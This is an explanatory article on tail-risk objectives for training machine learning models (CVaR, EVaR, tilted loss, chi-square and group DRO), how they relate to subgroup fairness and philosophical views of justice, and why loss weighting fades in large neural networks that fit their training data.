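The order VaR ≤ CVaR ≤ EVaR follows from these formulas. At its minimum, the CVaR formula equals the VaR plus an average of excesses, which cannot be negative. For the second inequality, suppose no weight $q_i$ exceeds $1/(\alpha N)$. Then $\log(N q_i)$ is at most $\log(1/\alpha)$, and so is its weighted average, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|u)$. The EVaR adversary can therefore choose any weights the CVaR adversary can, so the weighted loss it reaches is at least as high. In the example, the capped weights already reach the KL limit of 0.693, but the EVaR adversary gets a higher weighted loss within the same limit by putting 0.81 on one example.

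EVaR is also the tightest upper bound on VaR that follows from the Chernoff bound. Setting the Chernoff bound, $e^{-t(a - R(t))}$, equal to $\alpha$ and solving for the loss $a$ gives $R(t) + \log(1/\alpha)/t$, and EVaR is the smallest value of this expression over all positive $t$. For a standard normal distribution with $\alpha = 0.05$, the VaR is 1.64, the CVaR is 2.06 and the EVaR is 2.45.

### Other distances and other weights

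In chi-square DRO, the adversary must keep the chi-square divergence of $q$ from equal weights, which is the average of $(N q_i - 1)^2$, at or below some $r$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected loss can then rise to at most $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{r}$. The weights that reach this value increase linearly with the loss. If this would make some weights negative, the adversary sets them to zero, so in general each weight is proportional to the amount by which its loss exceeds a threshold, and is zero for losses below it.

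*Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) gives a family of formulas that includes both chi-square DRO and CVaR. It replaces the average excess in the CVaR formula with a $p$-norm (the $p$-th root of the average of the $p$-th powers) and $1/\alpha$ with its $p$-th root. Setting $p = 1$ gives CVaR, and $p = 2$ gives chi-square DRO with $r = 1/\alpha - 1$. For the four losses and $\alpha = 0.5$, the $p = 2$ value is 1.43, between the CVaR and the EVaR. Agrawal and colleagues add a measure that limits the sum of the absolute changes in weight, with the limit chosen so that the result is never below the EVaR. For the same losses and $\alpha$, it is 1.73.

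Spectral risk sorts the losses and gives each one a weight that depends only on its rank, with higher losses getting at least as much weight as lower ones. Weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give the four losses a spectral risk of 0.94. The ordinary average and CVaR are both special cases, and any other spectral risk is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels. The example above mixes 40% of the average, 30% of the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.75$, 20% of the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 10% of the maximum.

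### How much weight a high loss gets

Gupte, Prashanth and Bhat (2026), in *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples*, study a formula that makes the weights of several objectives easy to read off:

$$\min_c \left\{ c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i U(f_i - c) \right\}$$

Here $U$ is a convex function that the user chooses. A small change in the model also moves the best $c$, but because the best $c$ minimizes the objective, that movement has no first-order effect. Each example's gradient therefore gets a weight of $U'(f_i - c)/N$, where $U'$ is the slope of $U$.

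ERM uses $U(x) = x$, which has a slope of 1 for every loss. CVaR uses $U(x) = \max(x, 0)/\alpha$, whose slope jumps from 0 to $1/\alpha$ at the threshold. The tilted loss uses $U(x) = (e^{tx} - 1)/t$, which has slope $e^{tx}$, and the best $c$ is $R(t)$ itself. The average plus $\beta$ times the variance uses $U(x) = x + \beta x^2$. Its slope is negative for any loss more than $1/(2\beta)$ below the average, so lowering such a loss can raise the objective. A variant called monotone mean-variance replaces the negative slopes with zero, and its weights are again linear above a threshold.

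The table shows what each adversary does with the four losses at $\alpha = 0.5$.

| Objective | Loss 0.1 | Loss 0.2 | Loss 0.3 | Loss 2.0 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| CVaR | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| Chi-square DRO | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 1.43 |
| EVaR | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 1.66 |

CVaR gives the losses of 0.3 and 2.0 equal weight and gives no weight to the lower half of the losses. The other objectives use all four examples, though chi-square DRO would drop the loss of 0.1 at $\alpha = 0.3$.

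The difference between the two weightings matters most for extreme losses. Suppose 999 examples have a loss of 0.2 and one has a loss of 10, perhaps because its label is wrong. CVaR with $\alpha = 0.1$ gives that example at most 1% of the weight. The tilted loss at $t = 1$ gives it 95%, so a tilt that looks moderate for typical losses lets one example dominate training. If the example is instead a rare case that matters, CVaR's cap is a drawback because it limits the example's influence.

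Focal loss, which Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues proposed in 2017 for object detection in images, also puts more relative weight on hard examples, but its definition involves no adversary. It multiplies each example's log loss by a power of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label, then averages the results as usual. With a power of 2, log losses of 0.1 and 2.0 become about 0.001 and 1.50.

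Focal loss and TERM at a fixed tilt can both be written as the average of a transformed loss, but TERM's transformation, $e^{tf}$, has a different shape. Focal loss multiplies each example's original gradient by a factor that is close to zero for easy examples, rises to about 1.22 as the loss grows, and then falls towards 1. Very bad examples therefore count about as much as under ERM, and the emphasis on hard examples comes from down-weighting easy ones. Focal loss also changes the scale of the losses, so four losses of 0.5 have an average focal loss of 0.08.

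### Tilted value-at-risk

Minimising VaR directly can be reasonable when many labels are wrong, since a model with a low VaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ does well on half of the examples and may do arbitrarily badly on the rest. But VaR is neither smooth nor convex in general. CVaR is a poor substitute when $\alpha$ is large, because as $\alpha$ approaches 1, VaR approaches the smallest loss while CVaR approaches the average.

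Li and colleagues propose tilted value-at-risk (TiVaR) for this purpose. They start from a sharper Chernoff bound for losses that never fall below some floor $m$. For any tilt except zero, positive or negative, and any $a$ above the floor, the fraction of losses at or above $a$ is at most

$$\frac{e^{t(R(t) - m)} - 1}{e^{t(a - m)} - 1}$$

Setting this equal to $\alpha$, solving for $a$ and taking the best tilt gives

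$$\mathrm{TiVaR}_\alpha = \min_{t}\left\{ m + \frac{1}{t}\log\frac{e^{t(R(t)-m)} - (1-\alpha)}{\alpha} \right\}$$

where the search leaves out tilts that make the fraction inside the logarithm zero or negative. Because the search includes negative tilts, TiVaR can go below the average loss, all the way down to the floor. Li and colleagues prove that it always lies between VaR and EVaR. It has no fixed order with CVaR, as the four losses show when the floor is 0:

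| Measure | $\alpha = 0.25$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| TiVaR | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| CVaR | 2.00 | 1.15 | 0.83 |
| EVaR | 2.00 | 1.66 | 1.30 |

TiVaR is much closer to VaR than CVaR is at $\alpha = 0.75$, but CVaR is slightly closer at $\alpha = 0.5$. Li and colleagues likewise find, in experiments on mean estimation and linear regression, that TiVaR approximates VaR more tightly than CVaR does when $\alpha$ is close to 1.

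The result also depends on the floor, which Li and colleagues set to the lowest loss that any candidate model reaches on any example. Raising the floor from 0 to 0.1 lowers the TiVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ from 1.20 to 0.74, well below the CVaR. So for the same losses, TiVaR can be above or below CVaR depending on which other models were candidates.

### Coherence

In 1999 Philippe Artzner and colleagues listed four properties that a sensible measure of financial risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. A coherent measure must be monotone, so that higher losses never mean lower risk. Adding a fixed amount to every loss must add that amount to the risk, and multiplying every loss by a positive factor must multiply the risk by the same factor. The measure must also be subadditive, meaning that the risk of two positions held together never exceeds the sum of their separate risks.

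VaR is not subadditive. Suppose two independent loans each have a 3% chance of losing 1 and otherwise lose nothing. At $\alpha = 0.05$, each loan has a VaR of 0, but the pair has a VaR of 1 because the chance that at least one defaults is 5.9%. Gupte and colleagues note that this conflicts with the intuition that diversification should reduce risk.

Entropic risk fails the scaling test. At $t = 1$ the tilted loss of the four losses is 1.018, but doubling all four raises it to 2.69 instead of 2.04. Entropic risk therefore also fails subadditivity, since doubling a position is the same as adding an identical one. It does satisfy a weaker condition, convexity, meaning that the risk of a mixture of two positions is at most the same mixture of their risks. Convex risk measures are the monotone measures that meet this condition and for which adding a fixed amount to every loss adds the same amount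 to the risk.

The Donsker–Varadhan formula explains both results. For each fixed $q$, the expected loss minus the penalty is a straight-line function of the losses, and a maximum of straight-line functions is convex. Doubling the losses doubles the expected loss but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the adversary can move further from the original weights. Under a budget, the set of allowed weights doesn't depend on the losses, so doubling them doesn't let the adversary move further. Agrawal and colleagues cite the general result that every coherent measure is a worst case over some fixed set of distributions. CVaR, chi-square DRO and EVaR all have this form, so they are coherent.

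Convexity is the property that matters most for training. If each example's loss is convex in the model's parameters, any convex risk measure of those losses is too. VaR and TiVaR don't guarantee this. Neither does a negative tilt, because it takes a minimum over weights, whereas a positive tilt takes a maximum.

Unlike CVaR and EVaR, entropic risk can be computed in stages. For example, the four losses can be split into the pairs (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 2.0). At $t = 1$ the pairs have tilted losses of 0.151 and 1.475, and the tilted loss of those two numbers is 1.018, the same as for all four losses at once. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the pairs have CVaRs of 0.2 and 2.0, and the CVaR of those two numbers is 2.0, whereas the CVaR of all four losses is 1.15. According to the survey, Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer showed that, apart from the plain expected value, entropic risk is the only relevant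 measure with this property among those that depend only on the distribution of the losses. This property let Howard and Matheson compute their certain equivalent one step at a time.

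## Does emphasising high losses make a model fairer to subgroups?

Because the tilted loss allows calculation in stages, one tilt can act on groups and another on the examples inside them. Let group $g$ hold a share $p_g$ of the training data and have an average loss $L_g$. If the tilt acts only on groups, the objective is

$$J(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\sum_g p_g\, e^{\,t L_g}\right)$$

Li and colleagues derive the formula above from a two-level version of TERM, which has a second tilt inside each group. Letting the second tilt go to zero gives this formula, and setting it equal to $t$ gives ordinary TERM.

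Tilting by example and tilting by group can emphasise different groups. Suppose one group has losses of 0, 0, 0 and 2, and another has a loss of 0.6 on each of four examples. Ordinary TERM at $t = 1$ gives the largest weight to the example with a loss of 2, which is in the first group. Group-level tilting gives more weight to the second group, because its average loss is 0.6 and the first group's is 0.5.

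ERM selected model P, which has a loss of 0.10 for 98% of users and 2.00 for the other 2%, over model Q, which has a loss of 0.15 for everyone. At $t = 1$, the group-level tilted loss is 0.21 for P and 0.15 for Q, and Q has the lower tilted loss at any $t$ above about 0.3.

As with individual losses, $J(t)$ approaches the highest group loss as $t$ grows. The gap is at most $\log(1/p)/t$, where $p$ is the share of the worst group. Minimising the highest group loss is group DRO. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, write group DRO as

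$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Group DRO is thus distributionally robust optimisation in which the adversary may only mix the groups in new proportions. In a large neural network that already fits its training data, *OxonFair* (2024) notes, the solution is indistinguishable from that of ERM.

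### Minimax fairness and parity

Group DRO aims for minimax fairness, under which the worst-off group does as well as any available model allows. Parity criteria instead require groups to be equal in some respect. Demographic parity requires every group to receive positive decisions, such as loan approvals, at the same rate. Equal opportunity requires every group to have the same recall, which is the share of actual positives that the model identifies. Equalised odds requires the same recall and the same false positive rate, which is the share of actual negatives that the model wrongly flags.

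Suppose three classifiers have the following error rates on two groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 10% | 30% |
| Classifier B | 20% | 25% |
| Classifier C | 30% | 30% |

Requiring equal error rates selects C, although A is better for group 1 and no worse for group 2. Minimax fairness selects B. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) point out in *Minimax Group Fairness* that a model with equal error rates never gives any group a lower error rate than the minimax model does. If a model gives every group the same error rate $e$, then the minimax model's highest group error is at most $e$, so no group has an error rate above $e$.

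They compared the two methods on COMPAS, a set of arrest records from Broward County, Florida, used here to predict reoffending within two years. With groups defined by race and sex, the minimax model's group errors ranged from about 0.295 to 0.325. A method that equalised the errors raised every group's error to between 0.38 and 0.39, including the groups that had started out worst. These are errors on the training data, so they show how well each method reaches its goal, not how the models would do on new defendants. On hourly bike rentals in Seoul, with the seasons as groups, equalising raised the errors for winter and autumn and did not change them for the other two seasons.

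Their algorithm starts by weighting each group by its share of the data. In each round it fits a model to the weighted data, then multiplies each group's weight by an exponential of that group's error. For each prediction, the final model uses one of the rounds' models, chosen at random. After many rounds, a group's weight is its share times the exponential of its accumulated errors. Group-level tilted weights have the same form, but here the tilt keeps growing. The method needs group labels for training but not for prediction. This matters in credit and insurance, where the law may forbid using the labels to make predictions.

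A weakness of minimax fairness is that it ignores every group except the worst-off. It ranks classifiers A and C equally because both have a worst-group error of 30%. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) reports that 83% of the submissions to a 2021 search engine ranking contest tied when only each system's worst result counted. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks such ties by minimising the second-highest group error among the minimax models, then the third-highest, and so on. A finite tilt also breaks them, since every group keeps some weight.

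### A guarantee without group labels

When the data do not record who belongs to which group, ordinary TERM still limits the loss of every group above a given size. Let $S$ be any group with a share $\alpha$ of the examples and an average loss $L_S$. All the exponentials are positive, so their average over the whole dataset is at least $\alpha$ times their average over $S$. The exponential is convex, so its average over $S$ is at least $e^{tL_S}$. Therefore, for positive $t$,

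$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{\,t f_i} \;\ge\; \alpha\, e^{\,tL_S} \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_S \;\le\; R(t) + \frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

At the best choice of $t$ the right-hand side is the EVaR at level $\alpha$.

At $\alpha = 0.1$ and $t = 2$, the added term is $\log(10)/2$, or about 1.15. If the losses are log losses and the tilted loss is 0.5, the bound guarantees only that the group's average loss is at most 1.65. A loss of 1.65 corresponds to a typical probability of 19% on the right answer, compared with 61% for a loss of 0.5. A larger tilt shrinks the added term but raises $R(t)$. The bound is looser for smaller groups, with an added term of 2.30 at $\alpha = 0.01$ and $t = 2$.

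How loose this bound is depends on where the high losses fall. Suppose 90% of examples have a loss of 0.2 and 10% have a loss of 2.0. At $t = 2$ the tilted loss is 0.96, and the bound on the average loss of any tenth of the data is 2.11. If the high-loss examples make up one minority group, its average loss is 2.0 and the bound is nearly exact. If they are spread evenly across demographic groups, every group averages 0.38 and the bound is more than five times too high. Training responds to the losses the same way in both cases, although only the first has a disadvantaged group.

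Hashimoto and colleagues prove a counterpart for chi-square DRO, in which a radius of $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$, or 81 for a group of 10%, makes the worst-case loss an upper limit on the group's loss. A smaller radius of $1/\alpha - 1$, or 9, is enough, because that is the chi-square divergence when the group's examples have their weights multiplied by $1/\alpha$ and all other weights are set to zero. The worst-case loss can exceed the average by up to $\sqrt{r}$ standard deviations, where $r$ is the radius, so the smaller radius reduces this limit from nine standard deviations to three.

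### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues wanted such a guarantee because of a feedback loop. In their model, a company retrains its system in rounds on data from its current users. After each round, some users leave, at higher rates in groups with higher losses, and a fixed number of new users joins from each group. A poorly served group therefore supplies less data for the next round, and the next model can serve it even worse.

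This can happen even from a fair start. With their two equal groups at −1 and +1, the fitted value is 0 and everyone has a squared loss of 1. If users stay with probability $e^{-\text{loss}}$, 37% of each group stays. If chance then makes the +1 group larger by a small fraction $d$ and the other group smaller by $d$, the fitted value moves to $d$. The loss becomes about $1 - 2d$ for the +1 group and $1 + 2d$ for the other. The +1 group was already larger by a fraction $d$ and now keeps a fraction $2d$ more of its users, so its lead among those who stay is $3d$. After equal numbers of newcomers arrive, the lead is $3d \times 0.37$, or about $1.10d$. It grows by about 10% a round until the fitted value is close to +1, when fewer than 2% of the other group's users stay each round.

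They propose training with chi-square DRO in every round. They prove that no group's share falls below a chosen minimum if the worst-case loss stays low enough each time, though they concede that this condition is hard to verify in practice. In a simulated classification task with two groups, ERM's accuracy on the group that shrank fell sharply after about 300 rounds in most runs, while DRO kept it at about 80%.

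They then tested text autocomplete with people. They trained models to guess each word from the one before it, using 366,361 tweets estimated to be in African-American English or Standard American English. They built ten systems, one for each combination of five dialect mixtures and two training methods. Each of 1,000 online workers used one system to retype ten tweets in one dialect, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. For the African-American English tweets, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share willing to continue from 0.7 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for the Standard American English tweets.

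The workers were assigned a dialect, though, and may not have spoken it. Hashimoto and colleagues put the survey answers into their model and simulated the rounds, so they did not observe any group shrinking. Workers' comments suggested they cared more about help with slang than with common words, so some of the gain may come from a difference between the training loss and what users value.

### Tests on groups, devices and tasks

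Li and colleagues tested tilting on three problems in which the model did much worse on some parts of the data than on others. One was principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses each record into a few numbers that can be used to approximately rebuild it. They used credit records of people with more and less education. Each group's loss was its rebuilding error minus the lowest error that any compression of the same size could reach for that group alone. At $t = 200$ the two groups' losses were almost identical, matching the result of an existing minimax method. At $t = 10$ the gap narrowed less.

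Tilting was also tested in federated learning, in which many devices train one shared model without pooling their data. With 23 sensors that recorded passing vehicles, a tilt of 0.1 across devices raised accuracy on the worst 10% of devices from 0.421 to 0.707. Average accuracy was 0.853 with and without the tilt, so some other devices must have lost a little accuracy. q-FFL, a method designed for federated learning, reached 0.704 on the worst 10%. The large gain comes from only two or three sensors, because that is a tenth of 23.

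The last was meta-learning, which looks for a starting point from which a model can learn a new task from a few examples. Each task was to fit a different sine wave.

| Method | Mean error | Worst 10% of tasks | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tasks | 1.23 | 5.16 | 19.1 |
| Minimax over tasks | 1.25 | 4.85 | 14.31 |
| Tilt of 2 over tasks | 1.14 | 4.29 | 13.59 |

Tilting gave a lower worst-task error on new tasks than minimising the worst case directly. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of minimising a maximum over 5,000 training tasks.

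These experiments date from the early 2020s, and only the PCA one involved groups of people. In 2025, Konti and colleagues ran a more demanding comparison, using US census records of 47,621 people to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They combined three racial categories with the two income levels to make six groups, and trained on data with a different mix of education levels from the test data.

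| Method | Accuracy on worst group | Mean of the six group accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| DRO without groups | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Group DRO | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Group DRO with shifts inside groups | 0.61 | 0.71 |

ERM's result looks worse here than it would if measured by overall accuracy. About 76% of the people earn $50,000 or less, so a model that always predicted this would be 76% accurate overall, but its accuracy would average 0.5 over the six groups and be zero on three of them. ERM's figures are close to that pattern. Much of what group DRO corrected was therefore poor accuracy on high earners, which is visible because the groups are defined partly by income.

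The version of DRO without groups gave no protection. It guards against small changes to the examples, whereas TERM changes their weights, so this result does not directly test TERM. The last method in the table also guards against small changes to the examples within each group. Its lead over group DRO on this test is about the size of the variation between runs. When Konti and colleagues varied the mix of education levels in the test data more widely, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell to between 0.40 and 0.45, while the last method's stayed at 0.60 or above.

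### High loss without disadvantage

Errors and rare cases are hard to tell apart by their losses, and this also affects fairness. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary's corrupted examples can easily resemble a minority group. They also say their approach is unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the minority it implicitly protects may not match any group that has historically faced discrimination.

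Group labels help when some training labels are wrong. If 5% are wrong in every group, each group's average loss rises by a similar amount, so the comparison between groups changes little. Group labels do not help when one group is inherently hard to predict. Suppose the right answers for 20% of people are effectively coin flips. The lowest average log loss on them is $\log 2$, or 0.69, for any model. If the other 80% could have a loss of 0.3, group DRO does not distinguish between a model that gives them 0.3 and one that gives them 0.6, because the highest group loss is 0.69 either way.

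One answer is to subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss a model could achieve on that group alone, as the PCA experiment did. The coin-flip group then has an excess loss of zero and no longer determines the result. But this also hides a high loss caused by poor data about a group's members, which more effort could have improved. To tell whether the loss of 0.69 is unavoidable or a sign of neglect, we need to know how people collected the data.

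### Levelling down

A model can become more equal by getting worse for the better-off group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and illustrate it with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Its builders can catch more of the missed cancers by flagging more borderline Black patients, until the resulting false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains, they can close it by no longer flagging some borderline white patients, which makes the system miss more of their cancers without helping any Black patient.

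Parity criteria can make the better-off group worse off because they require two rates to match but do not specify the level. Builders usually pick the most accurate model among those that match. Changing the answer in borderline cases reduces accuracy only slightly in either group, so that model normally raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, on census income and German credit data. In each case, one group's rate rose and the other's fell. The researchers acknowledge that a drop for the better-off group does not prove that the drop was avoidable. They also cite work by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision improved equality by lowering average recall for every group.

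The objection that a fairness method may harm one group without helping another is strong against parity constraints but weak against tilting. The tilted loss always rises when one loss rises and the others stay the same, so such harm never improves TERM's objective. In group DRO, such harm can leave the objective unchanged but never improves it.

Group DRO can greatly increase the loss for most people to reduce it slightly for a few. Suppose we must choose between model P, whose worst-off 2% have a loss of 2.00, and a model with a loss of 1.99 for everyone. Group DRO selects the second model, while group-level tilting selects P until the tilt reaches about 390. A moderate tilt gives the worse-off extra weight but not all the weight, which is a reason to prefer it to group DRO even when group labels are available.

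Mittelstadt and colleagues connect these choices to a long debate in philosophy about what makes a distribution just. The positions they describe correspond roughly to training rules:

| View | What counts | Training rule |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The total, whoever gets it | ERM |
| Strict egalitarian | Equality for its own sake | Parity constraint |
| Prioritarian | Everyone's benefit, with more weight for the worse-off | Moderate positive tilt |
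| Maximin | Only the worst-off | Group DRO |
| Sufficientarian | Everyone reaching a decent minimum | Minimum rate for each group |

They favour the last rule as a first step. It could require, for example, that the system catch at least 85% of cancers in every group. A builder can often meet this requirement by lowering the score at which the system flags patients. *OxonFair* offers a toolkit that can enforce such a minimum. Choosing the minimum is a substantive decision, and doctors and patients can debate it more easily than they can debate the value of a tilt.

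### Errors, base rates and rights

Minimax fairness compares groups by a single number, which can hide what kind of mistake the model makes. For example, two groups might each have 100 defendants, of whom 50 in the first and 20 in the second will reoffend. A model flags 50 people in the first group, 30 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 12 of them correctly. In both groups, it catches 60% of reoffenders and 60% of its flags are correct. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 who would not reoffend in the first group and 8 of the 80 in the second, so the false positive rates are 40% and 10%. The difference in the groups' base rates, the shares who reoffend, is enough to cause this gap.

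The total error is 40% in the first group and 16% in the second, so minimax fairness prioritises lowering the first group's error. A model that missed only 3 of that group's reoffenders but flagged 35 people who did not reoffend would cut the group's error to 38% and count as an improvement, even though the group's false positive rate would be 70%.

A similar dispute surrounded COMPAS after ProPublica reported that it gave Black defendants higher risk scores than comparable white ones. Some wanted equal false positive rates, while others wanted calibration, meaning that a given score should imply the same chance of reoffending in every group. Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration is not necessary for fairness, because in ordinary hiring nobody thinks its absence is unfair bias.

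Diana and colleagues partly address this by applying the method to the error that matters. Minimising the worst false positive rate alone is trivial, since a model that never flags anyone has a rate of zero. They therefore minimise the overall error subject to a cap on every group's false positive rate. On COMPAS, the most accurate model had a false positive rate of about 0.37 in its worst group. A cap of 0.05 led to an overall error of 0.39, and a cap of zero led to 0.44. The method can show how much a cap raises the overall error, but it cannot determine how many missed reoffenders are acceptable to prevent one wrongful detention.

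Hashimoto and colleagues present their work as an application of the political philosophy of John Rawls, whose difference principle permits inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. Rawls asked what principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their place in society. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) traces his answer to Wald's rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that this rule was an unsuitable basis for morality. Hashimoto and colleagues say their argument inherits criticisms of Rawls, and among these they list Harsanyi's alternative, utilitarianism with diminishing returns.

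*From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) treats the objectives between the average and the worst case as degrees of risk aversion behind the veil of ignorance, where people don't yet know who they will be. The tilted loss fits this reading exactly, because it is the certain loss that someone with constant risk aversion $t$ would consider as bad as a random place among the people affected. The average corresponds to no risk aversion and the maximum to unlimited risk aversion. Choosing $t$ then means deciding how much risk people would accept behind the veil, and there is no reason to expect the answer to be either extreme.

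Rawls also gave equal basic liberties priority over the difference principle, and no loss function measures those liberties. A defendant's claim to a hearing on the facts of the case is just as strong after the average loss for the defendant's group has fallen. According to an essay from the Prindle Institute (2026), Rawls meant his conception of fairness for the basic structure of society, such as its constitution, courts, property law and economy, so it may not apply to an algorithm at all.

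Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, raises a problem that would remain even if emphasising high losses did make each model fairer to subgroups. Following the difference principle in every separate system does not ensure that society as a whole follows it. Suppose a lender can either give group A a loss of 5 and group B a loss of 0, or give each group a loss of 4. An employer can either give A a loss of 0 and B a loss of 5, or give each a loss of 4. Minimax fairness picks the equal losses both times, so each group's total loss is 8. The two rejected options would have given each group a total of 5.

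## Why can worst-group training fail in large neural networks?

Many neural networks are large enough to fit every training example almost perfectly, which researchers call interpolation. If no training example has a loss above 0.001, then the average loss, the tilted loss at any tilt and the highest group loss are all at most 0.001. Two networks can therefore score almost equally well on all these objectives even if one of them fails a whole group of people on new data.

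### Group DRO on networks that fit everything

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested group DRO on three tasks with a spurious correlation, where a feature usually goes with the right answer but is not the reason for it. In Waterbirds, the network classifies photographs as waterbirds or landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one against land. In CelebA, it decides whether a celebrity is blond, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never". The smallest group consists of pairs whose second sentence has such a word but follows from the first, and it contains 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs.

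Each combination of right answer and misleading feature was a group. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of new examples, in percent.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, usual settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| ERM, strong penalty | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| ERM, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
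| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With the usual settings, both methods got at least 99% of the worst group's training examples right. Group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. It helped on Waterbirds even though both networks fitted every training image, so interpolation does not always remove the benefit.

The strong penalty is an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. Sagawa and colleagues raised its usual coefficient 10,000-fold for Waterbirds and 1,000-fold for CelebA. The networks could then no longer fit every training example. Under ERM, the errors fell on the small groups, and worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds dropped to 35.7%, while group DRO kept it at 97.5%. Early stopping, which ends training before the network fits all the data, had a similar effect. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty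 did not help and only early stopping worked.

Comparing 6.7 with 86.0 exaggerates the benefit, since nobody would choose early stopping for ERM on Waterbirds. When Sagawa and colleagues picked the best settings for each method, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

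*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) gives an artificial example of how a model can fit a small group's training data and still fail on new examples from that group. The data had one reliable feature, one misleading feature that was easier to learn, and 1,200 features of pure noise. The ERM model used the misleading feature for the majority and used the noise to fit the remaining training examples. New minority examples have different noise, so the model got them wrong.

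Small groups are easier to memorise. Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant. At $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group (56 images) and 0.03 for the largest (3,498 images). Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

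### Why the weights fade

A classifier with two training examples shows what happens to weights during long training. Put a negative example at 0 on a line and a positive one at 1. Let the score at $x$ be $s(x - b)$, where $b$ is the boundary between the two answers and $s$ is the steepness. An example's margin is its score, with the sign reversed for negative examples, so the margins are $sb$ and $s(1-b)$. The exponential loss is $e^{-\text{margin}}$, and the log loss is nearly the same when margins are large. If the positive example has weight $w$, the total loss is

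$$e^{-sb} + w\,e^{-s(1-b)}$$

and for a given $s$ the best boundary is

$$b = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\log w}{2s}$$

With $w = 10$, the boundary is at 0.27 when $s = 5$, at 0.38 when $s = 10$ and at 0.49 when $s = 100$. Once the classifier separates the two examples, a larger $s$ always lowers the loss, so training keeps raising it. So the boundary moves towards the midpoint, where it would be without weights. Multiplying an exponential loss by $w$ is the same as subtracting $\log w$ from the margin, and this fixed amount matters less as the margins grow.

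The midpoint is the maximum-margin boundary, the one furthest from the nearest training examples. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on losses of this type tends to this boundary whenever a linear classifier can separate the data. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that fixed weights do not change this limit. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a short argument for whole-number weights. A weight of 3 is equivalent to including the example three times, and extra copies do not change which boundary is furthest from the data.

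Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already seen the effect in practice. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights affected the networks early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to how often the networks answered "dog". On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting points. This comparison favours the weighted models, because each was a majority vote of nine networks. A 2025 replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, reached the same conclusion using artificial data and the same image collection.

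The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. In one of Byrd and Lipton's tests, which used the language model BERT, the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle. People usually adapt BERT to a new task with three or four passes, so weights can still matter in ordinary training.

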